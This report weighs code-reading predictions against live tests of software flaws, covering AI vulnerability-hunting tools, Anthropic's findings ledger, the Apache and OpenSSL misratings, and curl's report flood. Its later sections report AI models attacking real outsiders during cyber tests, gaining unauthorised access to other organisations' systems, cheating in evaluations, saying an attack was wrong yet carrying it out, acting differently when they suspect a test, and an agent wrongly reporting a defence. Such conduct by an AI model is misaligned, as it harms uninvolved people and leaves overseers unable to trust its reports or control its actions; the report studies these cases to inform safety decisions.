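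Counts of exploited flaws also vary by source. Google's threat intelligence group recorded about 18 a month in 2026, while VulnCheck's total averages more than 80 a month.

Google's data suggests that flaws found with AI are more severe in one respect, because they more often allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the flaws Google considered likely AI discoveries allowed this, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google also rated 58% of the AI discoveries as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% for the rest. That leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings, so the most dangerous flaws don't seem to be more common among AI discoveries.

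Google attributes much of the difference to what researchers target with their AI agents, which is often critical infrastructure. Public records also miss many AI discoveries. The figures therefore reflect which flaws people look for with AI more than whether a model can recognise a severe one.

A large share of flaws can be severe even if few are attacked. Attackers need only a few reliable ways in, and they tend to choose widely used products that they can reach from the internet. They can move fast when a flaw suits them. One group exploited an AI-discovered flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

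### Flaws that nobody has attacked

A flaw can be exploitable even if nobody ever attacks it. While the office-supplies company's page lacked the check, a customer could have read other people's invoices by changing the invoice number, even if nobody thought of it or the company fixed the page before anyone tried. Someone may also have done so without the company noticing.

Attack records are a poor test of predictions that a flaw is exploitable, because an exploitable flaw may never be attacked. Suppose a model correctly identifies 1,000 exploitable flaws and attackers use 14 of them. Scored against the attack records, its precision would be 1.4%, even though every prediction was right.

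Low rates of attack help in deciding what to fix first, but they come from a time when writing a working exploit often took an expert days or weeks. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to study published fixes and turn them into attacks more quickly. If that makes exploits much easier to write, attackers could start using flaws that were previously not worth the effort, and forecasts based on older attacks would be too low.

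## How many predicted flaws survive a live test?

Unlike attack records, a live test can check directly whether a predicted flaw is exploitable. Several systems now use a model to predict flaws and then run the software to test the predictions. In the studies below, between 3% and 76% of the predictions survived. Much of that range comes from differences in which predictions were tested and what counted as proof.

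### From 376 suspicions to 144 reproduced flaws

Korda and Evron ran OpenAnt on eight open-source projects, including WordPress, OpenSSL and two tools for automating office workflows, Flowise and n8n. OpenAnt's early stages narrowed the code to 586 functions that outside input seemed able to reach and endanger. Claude Opus 4 then read them and flagged 376 as possibly vulnerable.

In the next stage, the same model had to reason as a remote attacker with a browser but no administrator account or server access. A flaw counted only if it harmed someone other than the attacker. The model also had to consider several approaches before giving up, because in early trials it often stopped after one approach and missed flaws.

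This stage kept 190 findings and rejected 186. It commonly rejected findings because the program cleaned the input, a login blocked the attack, or the attacker could affect only their own data. For example, it would reject a finding about the office-supplies site if a customer could change the invoice number but reach only their own invoices.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a test for each of the 190 findings, and the system ran each test in an isolated container. The tests confirmed 144 findings, which is 76% of the 190, or 91% of the 158 with a clear outcome. The higher figure is a fair estimate only if the other 32, whose tests were inconclusive or ended in an error, resemble those 158. They may not, because a flaw that is hard to set up in a container may also have been hard for the model to analyze.

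Nobody tested the 186 findings that the model rejected, so the results give some idea of how often its predictions of exploitable flaws were right, but not of how often its rejections were wrong. If 10% of the rejected findings were real, the system discarded about 19 flaws.

The confirmation rate also varied widely by type of flaw. The tests confirmed 16 of 18 predicted flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder and 21 of 29 missing access checks, the type of flaw on the invoice page, but only 2 of 6 flaws that could exhaust a system's resources. Flowise and n8n supplied 147 of the 190 findings, so the overall rate of 76% mostly describes those two programs. In OpenSSL, the model flagged 28 functions and kept 3, of which the tests confirmed 1.

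Korda and Evron, who built OpenAnt, overstate the case when they call the 76% "independent validation" of the attacker reasoning. A closely related model wrote the tests, and no person intervened at any stage. Each result also came from the test's own output, so a badly written test could record a success when the attack had failed.

### Who decides that an attack worked?

*Ulysses* measured how often agents are right when they claim their own exploits worked. On small Python web programs with known answers, a simple agent's claims were right 19% of the time, compared with 42% for a more elaborate system that explored several possible attacks at once. These rates don't transfer directly to OpenAnt, which had already filtered its findings and used different models, but they are a good reason to want a separate oracle to judge whether an exploit worked.

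The Ulysses system has an oracle that uses planted secrets like Antiproof's and also watches for other effects of an attack. For the invoice page, such an oracle could put a random code on one customer's invoice and check whether the agent returns the code while logged in as another customer.

Shakevsky and colleagues ran Antiproof on a much larger scale. A model first writes search rules based on known flaws, and the rules pick out suspicious code. This produced 17,574 candidates across 50 projects with 136 million lines of code. These led to 1,212 proofs of vulnerability, which test a flaw in isolation, and 510 end-to-end proofs of exploitability.

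Only 3% of Antiproof's candidates reached the last stage, but that doesn't mean its predictions were worse than OpenAnt's, because the two survival rates are measured from different points. Antiproof's rules are meant to miss as little as possible, and later stages remove the false alarms. OpenAnt's 76% is the survival rate among the functions left after a model had rejected half of those flagged.

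Results for individual projects show how much can change in the final step.

| Project | Candidates | Proofs of vulnerability | Proofs of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD (operating system) | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD (operating system) | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| MariaDB (database) | 1,069 | 100 | 63 |
| QEMU (hardware emulator) | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| vLLM (runs language models) | 251 | 56 | 49 |

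OpenBSD and FreeBSD are related operating systems, and their figures are close in every column except the last. FreeBSD's defences may have stopped most of the attacks, or its test environment may have been a poor copy of a real installation. The counts don't show which explanation is right, and the two explanations have opposite implications for someone who runs FreeBSD.

Antiproof's oracles also vary in strength. Those for reading files, running code and getting past a login use a planted secret. The denial-of-service oracle checks only whether the program crashes, stops responding or never finishes, which is easier to cause by accident.

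Shakevsky and colleagues selected 100 of their findings for manual review and had received 12 public vulnerability identifiers by the time they published. That number is small partly because review and disclosure take time, so it isn't a success rate. But most of the 510 proofs rely on human-reviewed oracles and test environments rather than on a person's judgment of each flaw.

With its best model, Antiproof detected 64 (97%) of 66 known flaws, 20 of which attackers had used. General coding agents found 56–59% when they had 30 minutes per target. Antiproof's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because its researchers learned common patterns by studying more than 400 published vulnerabilities in the evaluated projects, which may have included some of the test flaws.

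### Checking a standard before running the code

Reasoning can remove more false alarms than execution if the model consults the right documents. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the software that mobile operators use to manage phone connections. Its components often accept one another's messages without checking them, so a malformed message can crash them.

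iFinder uses Claude Opus 4.5 to look for places where a program relies on part of a message without checking it. Many of the flaws it predicts are not real, because the program already made the check when an earlier message arrived. A second agent therefore checks the mobile-network standard for which messages must come first and reads the code that handles them. A third agent writes a proof of concept, runs it in a test network and revises it up to five times.

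The researchers tested each combination of steps on software with 22 known flaws.

| Steps used | False alarms | Precision | Known flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 62 | 37% | 15 of 22 |
| Also checking the standard | 19 | 65% | 15 of 22 |
| Also running a proof of concept | 12 | 75% | 15 of 22 |

The precision figures also count 21 real flaws that weren't on the list. Checking the standard removed 43 false alarms, and running the code removed only 7 more. Neither step wrongly removed any of the 15 known flaws. OpenAnt lacks this kind of evidence about its rejections. But with so few known flaws, the true share wrongly removed could be as high as about 22%.

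The recall of 68% is probably optimistic because Lin and colleagues tested iFinder on the same 22 flaws they used to derive its search patterns. It still missed seven, four because the patterns were too general to cover them and three because it couldn't follow a long path through the code.

Results on new flaws are more persuasive. In seven open-source core networks, the researchers reported 84 previously unknown flaws, and developers confirmed 83. In the earlier experiment, about a quarter of the automatic system's reports were false alarms that people had to identify by hand. The 84 are probably what remained after similar checking, so the 99% confirmation rate is not the precision of the automatic system alone.

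The team also tried its proofs of concept on two commercial 5G networks. Two crash flaws affected one of them, and a flaw that let an attacker redirect a phone user's traffic affected both. Most of the open-source flaws don't seem to have carried over, which is unsurprising because the commercial products have different code. A successful test on one product therefore doesn't show that every product that does the same job has the flaw.

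### How often does a live test miss a real flaw?

Researchers can measure this by giving a testing system flaws they already know are real. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did so with 40 critical flaws in web applications. Their GPT-4o agents received each flaw's type, its location in the source code and a running copy of the application. A separate program decided whether each attack had worked, for example by checking whether the database had changed.

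AXE confirmed 12 of the 40 real flaws (30%). Without the source code or the flaw's location, it confirmed 4 (10%), the same as two existing tools that also work from outside. The prediction from code analysis tripled the number of flaws the live test confirmed, but the test still failed on 70% of them. Two of the other systems have comparable results.

| System | Flaws tested | Real flaws confirmed | Real flaws missed |
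|---|---|---|---|
| AXE | Web applications | 12 of 40 | 70% |
| Ulysses | Web applications | 10 of 25 | 60% |
| iFinder | Mobile core networks | 19 of 22 | 14% |

These figures aren't a fair ranking of the systems, because the systems used different models and were tested on different flaws. Many of the flaws in the iFinder results crash the program, which is easy to notice. Triggering the web flaws often requires a login, a particular setting or several steps in the right order. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one would probably miss fewer of the 40 flaws in the AXE results.

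How far a failed test should change someone's mind depends on this miss rate. Let p be the chance that a prediction is real before the test, and s the share of real flaws that the test can confirm. If the test never confirms a false prediction, then:

chance that the flaw is real after a failed test = p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

Suppose half of the predicted flaws are real (p = 50%). If a test confirms 30% of real flaws, as AXE's did, a prediction it fails to confirm still has a 41% chance of being real. If the test confirms 86%, as iFinder's did, the chance drops to 12%. Treating an unconfirmed prediction as proof of safety is therefore a much larger mistake with the first test.

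The AXE paper examines 25 of the failures, some of which had more than one cause. In 15, the agents misunderstood what the flaw allowed an attacker to do. In 11, they targeted the wrong part of the application, and in 11 they skipped something the attack required, such as a login or a change of settings. Most of these failures came from a wrong understanding of the application, so better attack code would not have fixed them.

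Sometimes an agent blamed a defence that wasn't there. In one case, it sent badly formed requests, got nothing useful back and concluded that the application had a defence against the attack. It then kept sending requests with the same mistake, so the test never reached the flaw. Anyone who read only the agent's conclusion would have been wrongly reassured.

*Ulysses* describes a similar error in the network-management program rConfig. Its code includes a component that stops users from reaching files outside a permitted folder, but one download page doesn't use it. When the agents had no hint about the flaw, this protection misled them, and they failed to confirm that an attacker could reach the vulnerable page. They succeeded when given a static analyser's warnings, even though these included many other suspected flaws.

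Across all 25 applications, the system confirmed 10 flaws when it was told which component was affected and 4 when it was not. A vague or mistaken prediction can therefore make the live test fail even if the application has a real flaw.

### Choosing which weakness to attack first

A tester who has a list of possible weaknesses must decide which to try. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, make this decision on 12 deliberately vulnerable web systems. The models saw what an outsider could learn about each system but had no source code. At each step of an attack, the models and experts rated every known weakness from 0 to 4 for how useful it would be next.

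The researchers scored each model by taking the correlation between its ranking and the experts' ranking and multiplying it by the overlap between their highest-rated weaknesses. A perfect match scores 1. The models averaged 0.25, and simply sorting weaknesses by CVSS severity scored 0.245.

Because the score multiplies the two measures, a model whose ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' and whose top choices overlap with theirs by half would also get only 0.25. The comparison with CVSS is more informative because it shows that the average model's judgment added almost nothing to a standard severity score. A typical mistake was to judge each weakness separately and miss that one attack becomes possible only after another has succeeded.

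Yang and colleagues then measured how often GPT-4o completed a whole attack. They ran a fixed sequence of steps three times on each system. In some versions, they replaced part of the model's work with the experts' answers.

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Model does every step | 31% |
| Experts supply the list of weaknesses | 50% |
| Experts supply the filtered list | 53% |
| Experts supply the ranking | 67% |

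The experts' ranking more than doubled the success rate, so poor judgment about what to attack probably caused many of the failures. But the ranking doesn't explain all of the improvement, since a ranked list also shows which weaknesses exist, and the experts' unranked list alone raised success to 50%.

Even with the experts' ranking, a third of the runs failed on systems that human testers had already broken into. Two fully autonomous agents, PentestAgent and VulnBot, succeeded in 3% and 6% of runs. These results all come from older models, so they don't indicate how often current agents would succeed, but they show that a model can fail to break into a system for reasons unrelated to how secure it is.

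### What Anthropic's 94.2% measures

The largest public record of such checks is Anthropic's ledger. By November 2, 2026, Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, trying to reproduce each one, and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. Claude could often run the code during its search, so this rate doesn't measure how well it predicts flaws from reading code alone.

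The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the sample isn't random, and the other 31,590 may include a larger share of false alarms. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without the independent check, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

"Valid" findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that attackers can't normally reach, so some valid findings are not exploitable. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

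VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the true-positive rate could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% when the ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. The duplicates reduce the number of new discoveries, but they are a weak objection to the rate, because a flaw that someone else also found is still real.

Withdrawn findings could matter more, since some may have been false. In the extreme case that all 419 were reviewed findings that Anthropic still counts as valid, the true rate would fall to 88%.

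VulnCheck is right to ask for an explanation of the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that on August 26 the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and judged 4,576 valid. By November 2, they had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number of valid findings had grown by 1,433. New reviews alone can't account for that increase. Either at least 65 older findings became valid after the firms or Anthropic reconsidered them, or Anthropic changed which findings it counts. Both could be legitimate.

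VulnCheck also emphasises that the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, a figure that Poireault (2026) brought to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patched findings on the same date, so the ledger's label seems to leave out many fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with the dashboard and found part of it sound and part based on a reading that the figures don't support. He also notes that the ledger excludes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

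A low number of fixes reflects how fast maintainers can work more than whether the findings are real. In an earlier review, Garrity found 18 cases in which developers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Those reports were almost certainly correct, though of little use to the maintainers.

His stronger argument is that maintainers are better placed to judge whether attackers can reach a component and whether a flaw crosses the project's security boundary, as the curl team's much stricter verdicts suggest. The 94.2% is good evidence that most of the reviewed findings were real bugs, but it is still unknown how many of them a realistic attacker could exploit.

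### A crash in the wrong place and other test errors

A live test can confirm a flaw that the model never predicted. In all 12 false alarms left at the end of the iFinder experiment, the proof of concept crashed the program, so the system recorded a success, but the crash came from a different flaw earlier on the same path. Lin and colleagues discovered this by comparing each crash's location with the one iFinder had predicted.

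Such a crash is still useful to a maintainer because it reveals a real bug. But the report points to the wrong code, and a developer who changes only that code will leave the bug in place. Counting these crashes as successful predictions would have raised the precision from 75% to 100%.

A planted secret can show that an attack worked but not which flaw it exploited, so *Ulysses* calls its oracle "mechanism blind." When the researchers were looking for a particular flaw, they also required the successful request to match the expected page and type of attack.

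An unrealistic setup can cause both false positives and false negatives. If the test turns on a feature that most users leave off, it may confirm a flaw that affects few of them. OpenAnt's containers have only 512 MB of memory, so a program that runs out of memory there might run normally on a company's server. An attack that would work on the real system may also fail in the test because the copy lacks special hardware or an outside login service. Shakevsky and colleagues expect both kinds of error where they can't reproduce a system accurately.

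The result of a live test also depends on what access the attacker is assumed to have. To exploit the mobile-network flaws, an attacker must get messages to components that operators have traditionally kept isolated. Lin and colleagues argue that mistakes in cloud settings can expose these components, and they found that ordinary phone traffic could carry the attacker's messages to them in five of the seven open-source networks. If an operator has closed those routes, the code is still faulty but the flaw might not be exploitable.

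Flaws that depend on rare timing are especially easy to miss. Suppose the office-supplies company gives each customer a voucher that should work once. The program checks that the voucher is unused, accepts the order and then marks the voucher as used. If two orders arrive at almost the same time, both may pass the check before the program marks the voucher. Programmers call this a race condition.

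A model reading the code might notice that a check and an update are separate steps and correctly predict a timing-dependent flaw, but a live test can still reject the prediction if no attempt hits the right moment. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, 100 attempts will all fail about 37% of the time. OpenAnt stops each test after two minutes, and Korda and Evron acknowledge that timing-dependent flaws are hard to reproduce automatically.

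## When does analysis on paper mislead a safety decision?

A wrong prediction does harm only when it changes what somebody does. How large an error it takes to change a decision depends on how burdensome it would be to act and how much damage an attack would do.

### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple rule is to act when the expected loss from doing nothing is larger than the cost of acting. If p is the probability of a harmful exploit, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of acting, then:

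act if p × L > C

This is the same as acting whenever p is above C / L. Suppose the office-supplies company suspects that its invoice page lacks the access check. Taking the page offline and rewriting it in a hurry would cost $20,000, and a leak of customers' invoices would cost $500,000. For simplicity, assume that somebody will exploit the flaw if it is there and that the rewrite removes the risk completely. The company should then act if the chance of a harmful exploit is above $20,000 / $500,000, or 4%.

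An overconfident model can lead a company to underestimate its risk. Suppose a model reads the code, finds what looks like a check in the gateway and gives a 99% probability that the page is safe, but such predictions are wrong one time in ten. The company calculates a 1% chance of losing $500,000, an expected loss of $5,000, and leaves the page alone. The expected loss is actually $50,000, so the company should have rewritten the page.

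Overconfidence can also reverse the decision in the other direction, as when a model estimates a 60% chance that a flaw is real and the true chance is 2%.

| Error | Model's estimate | Expected loss by that estimate | True chance | True expected loss | Average cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | 1% | $5,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Exaggerated alarm | 60% | $300,000 | 2% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

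Many errors don't change the decision. If the model had estimated the chance at 90% when it was really 30%, it would have been badly calibrated, but the company would have rewritten the page either way.

### Apache's web server in 2002

In June 2002, Mark Litchfield was testing Oracle's software for flaws when he found that a malformed request could disrupt the Apache web server on Windows. The bug was in the code for chunked encoding, a way of sending a message in pieces. The Apache Software Foundation (2002) investigated and published a bulletin on June 17 explaining what the bug would do on different kinds of computer.

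The Foundation thought that an attacker on 64-bit systems could probably control the overflow, the data that spilled past the memory reserved for it, and run their own code on the server. It said that on 32-bit Unix systems the overflow would only crash the process. Apache would then start a new one, so an attacker could slow the site down but not take it over.

Three days later, the Apache Software Foundation replaced the bulletin. It admitted that it had "previously reported that 32-bit platforms were not remotely exploitable" and that a working exploit by the hacker group Gobbles had since proved otherwise. Quirks in some 32-bit systems made an attack possible. The Foundation rated the risk as high because exploits were already circulating. It also warned that early patches from the security company ISS and others did not fix the whole problem, so people who had installed one might have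 wrongly thought they were safe. By July 3, LWN's *Apache 'chunk handling' vulnerability* (2002) was reporting a sighting of a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that used the flaw.

The Foundation underestimated the damage the bug could do, which is L in the decision rule, though it never denied that the bug existed. Someone running a 32-bit server would have decided whether to upgrade by considering the harm from a few crashes, when an intruder could actually take control of the machine.

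The reasoning may have been right for most 32-bit systems, but the claim covered all of them, so one working exploit refuted it. The Foundation had also written in a hurry, because ISS published the flaw first and forced an early release. The original bulletin advised all users to upgrade, so it misled only those who used the platform details to decide how quickly to do so. We can't tell from the bulletins how many users did that.

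### OpenSSL's critical flaw in 2022

Twenty years later, the developers of the encryption library OpenSSL made the opposite mistake about a similar kind of bug. In late October 2022, they announced that their next release would fix a critical vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine reports rumours that it could be as bad as Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw from 2014. The developers of Fedora Linux postponed their release to mid-November to include the repaired library, according to Phoronix's *OpenSSL Outlines Two High Severity Vulnerabilities*.

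OpenSSL had lowered the rating from critical to high by the time it released the fix on November 1. OpenSSL (2022) explains that the bug let an attacker overwrite four bytes of memory, and that such bugs can let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. In the week before the release, several organisations that had received advance notice tested the flaw and found that, on certain versions of Linux, the four bytes landed in memory the program had not yet used, so the overwrite had no effect. Many modern systems also have protections that would usually turn an attack into a crash. OpenSSL reserves the critical rating for flaws that are likely to let attackers run code in common situations, and it decided that this one no longer qualified.

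In both cases, everybody agreed that the code was wrong, but they disagreed about what lies next to the overflowing memory. That depends on the computer and how the program was built, not only on the source code. When OpenSSL's developers lowered the rating, they pointed out that they can't know how every system arranges its memory, so an attacker might still be able to run code on some systems. They had no evidence that anyone had attacked the flaw and knew of no working exploit that ran code.

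The critical rating was too high by the project's own policy, but the early warning was probably still reasonable. A takeover flaw in such a widely used library could do enormous damage, so even a small probability would justify preparing for it. The advice was also still to upgrade as soon as possible after the rating was lowered. The exaggeration mainly affected how urgently people treated the release, and the Fedora delay was one of the resulting harms.

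### How unproven reports overwhelmed curl

When a software project reports a flaw, the warning comes from people who know the code and have a reputation to protect. False alarms become much more common when anyone can submit a report and earn a reward.

The curl project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019 and had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025. But only about 5% of the reports it had received that year were genuine. Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of those reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports produced with AI.

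Each report took three or four of the curl security team's seven members half an hour or more apiece, and sometimes up to three hours. At a success rate of 5%, the team had to read 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, which would take at least 30 to 40 hours. Some members might have had only three hours a week for curl.

AI was only part of the problem. About three quarters of the reports were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor recognisable AI slop, although Stenberg suspected that AI had helped to write some of them. The underlying problem was that someone who could generate a report in minutes had reason to send it for even a small chance of earning $1,000, while the curl team had to do the work of checking it.

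Curl closed the reward programme on February 1, 2026. It had also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many projects, but returned in March because GitHub's system wasn't good enough. *High-Quality Chaos*, an April post by Stenberg, says slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI. Reports had doubled, and Stenberg put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%. If each report still took the same minimum time, the team would need about 10 to 13 hours to find a real vulnerability, roughly a third of the time it needed before.

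Ending the rewards may have helped, but better models probably mattered more. In a poll Stenberg ran, people from dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend. Curl's new policy would not have caused it in all of those projects.

Even skilled reviewers produce many findings that turn out not to be vulnerabilities. In June 2026, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week of examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the week produced a list of 22 issues, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

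GitHub kept its own reward programme but now asks reporters for a proof of concept, which makes them do more of the work. *Ulysses* estimates that about half of the reviewed vulnerability notices published in GitHub's database in May 2026 lacked a proof of concept.

### From questions to hands-on tests of AI models

AI developers and governments face a similar choice when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They can ask it questions about hacking or biology, or give it a practice system and see whether it breaks in.

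The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has used both methods since its early work. Its February 2024 plans, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, include sets of questions that test what a model can do. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how a model answered hundreds of open-ended questions, typically five times each, and another model graded the answers using guidance from experts.

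Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen called question-and-answer testing AISI's broadest and fastest tool, but said a full assessment would always combine it with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised trials with people. They also often saw question writers produce exam-like questions when they should have imitated what a real user would ask. A model can know the facts in an exam answer and still be unable to carry out a long task that requires choosing tools and recovering from mistakes.

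AISI came to rely mainly on hands-on tests of cyber skills, such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI then added simulated networks that require a long series of steps. Anthropic cites AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete two of these networks from start to finish. Anthropic also supported two benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that measure whether models can develop working exploits.

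In AISI's results from May 2024, the models' written answers made them look much more capable than their hacking did. Data Phoenix reports that three of the five models tested did about as well as human experts on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, although the experts had web search and up to an hour. In the same round of tests, AISI (2024) found that models could solve simple hacking challenges aimed at high school students but struggled with university-level ones.

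This comparison is imperfect because the subjects were different. The models may have been better at biology than at hacking, regardless of how AISI tested them. A fair comparison would ask the same models about hacking and then have them do it, but AISI does not appear to have published such results.

Hands-on tests can also give different impressions of the same model. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it saw "continued improvement" on single challenges but "significant improvement" on the multi-step simulations. A hands-on score can also be too low because the test limits computing power, or too high because the model cheats. AISI has found that models score higher when allowed more computing power, and that cheating occurred in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

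### When a model's answers don't match its conduct

Testers can also try to predict whether a model would take an action by asking it whether the action would be wrong. This method predicts the model's conduct rather than a flaw in software, and an AISI investigation from October 2026 shows that it can fail badly.

In July 2026, while AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge with internet access switched on, the model tried to attack people uninvolved in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 test runs. According to AISI (2026), these actions caused no real-world harm.

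In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation. During long tasks, a model's earlier work is regularly condensed into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. In some trials, they let the model continue the task with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. In others, they asked it directly whether the attack would do harm and whether it was allowed.

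After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but after 16 it still attacked in every trial the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials (12%). With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Anyone who relied on the model's answers would have thought an attack unlikely when it was almost certain. That error in the decision rule's p is large enough to reverse nearly any decision about what the model should have access to.

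Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked after giving similar answers. The size of the gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. All the trials began in the middle of a hacking task, after many failed attempts, so they don't show that a model's answers are equally unreliable in other situations.

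Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning. It often gave invalid reasons for believing that the target was simulated, and those reasons always supported continuing the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Watching what a model does gives better evidence than asking it, but it can also mislead. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, and the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test of its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra posed the opposite problem. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of runs, but in 89% it had stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had believed the targets were real. Ordinary software rarely raises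 this problem, because it normally does the same thing whether or not somebody is testing it.

### The case for desk analysis

Desk analysis is possible before a system exists, when fixing a flaw may only mean changing a diagram. It can also find real flaws before attackers do. Someone auditing OpenSSL's code reported the four-byte flaw on October 17, 2022, and Viktor Dukhovni found a related flaw the next day while analysing the first. The project misrated the four-byte flaw, but without the audit it might not have known the flaw existed.

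Analysis on paper also covers far more code than people can test. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and people had checked 1,752 of those (28%). The scan was only partly analysis on paper, but it shows that a model can report flaws much faster than people can check them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. A team with thousands of components needs some kind of analysis to choose which ones to test live.

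Analysis on paper is sometimes the only safe option. A test that crashes an infusion pump could interrupt a patient's medicine, and one that disables a controller in a power station could cut off electricity. Testers can use a spare device or a copy if they have one. If the only available system is keeping patients alive, they should not test an attack on it.

Live tests that use AI agents also risk attacks on systems outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and the models were online. Anthropic found only three of the four cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. AISI no longer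 enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### Which evidence is enough?

When a fix is cheap, analysis on paper is enough. If adding the missing check to the invoice page takes a programmer two hours and costs $200, the company should add it even if the chance of a harmful exploit is only 0.1%. Proving the flaw first would cost more than fixing it. The same reasoning applied to most Apache users in 2002, who could upgrade without working out whether an attacker could take over their system.

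A desk analysis that concludes a system is safe needs more scrutiny, especially if it rests on a prediction rather than a fact that anyone can check. People using OpenSSL 1.1.1 were safe from the 2022 flaws because the faulty code first appeared in version 3.0.0, which is true on every computer. Apache's reassurance was a prediction about how a wide range of systems would behave, and a single exception made it wrong. A fact like the version number can justify doing nothing, but a prediction like Apache's should do so only if the possible loss is small or someone has tested the systems in question. The same applies when a model dismisses a scanner's warning.

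When acting is expensive, a live test may be worthwhile, but only if the result could change the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the invoice page is exploitable and the rewrite still costs $20,000. If a test that confirms 86% of real flaws, as iFinder's did, failed to confirm this one, the chance would fall to 1.5%. That is below the 4% threshold, so the company could leave the page alone. Testing would cut the company's expected cost from $20,000 to about $8,700, so the test would be worth up to $11,300.

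AXE's test confirmed only 30% of real flaws. If a test like that failed to confirm the flaw, the chance that the flaw is real would fall to 7.2%. The company should still rewrite the page in that case, so it gains nothing by running the test first. It would lose money if a manager took the result as proof that the page was safe.

The curl case needs a different standard because volunteers have to check other people's predictions. Someone who suspects a flaw from reading the code can reasonably investigate it on their own time, but they should usually provide an input that reproduces the problem before asking volunteers to investigate. Projects should allow exceptions for flaws that are dangerous or very hard to trigger, such as those that depend on rare timing, if the report explains exactly what is wrong in the code. Even when a report includes a reproducing input, the maintainers have to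 decide whether the bug affects security.

An AI model's expert-level answers to dangerous questions are a good reason to run hands-on tests and prepare safeguards, but they don't show that the model could carry out an attack. Poor answers are only weak reassurance, because the questions may not resemble the ones a real attacker would need answered.

Decisions about a model's conduct need stronger evidence. Given the Mythos 5 results, a model's statement that misusing important systems would be wrong is not a good enough reason for a developer to give it access to them. Good behaviour in a realistic test is better evidence, but it counts for much less if the model recognised the test. When neither is convincing, the developer can limit what the model can access. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend this for test environments, which they think should prevent a model from causing harm even if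 it tries.
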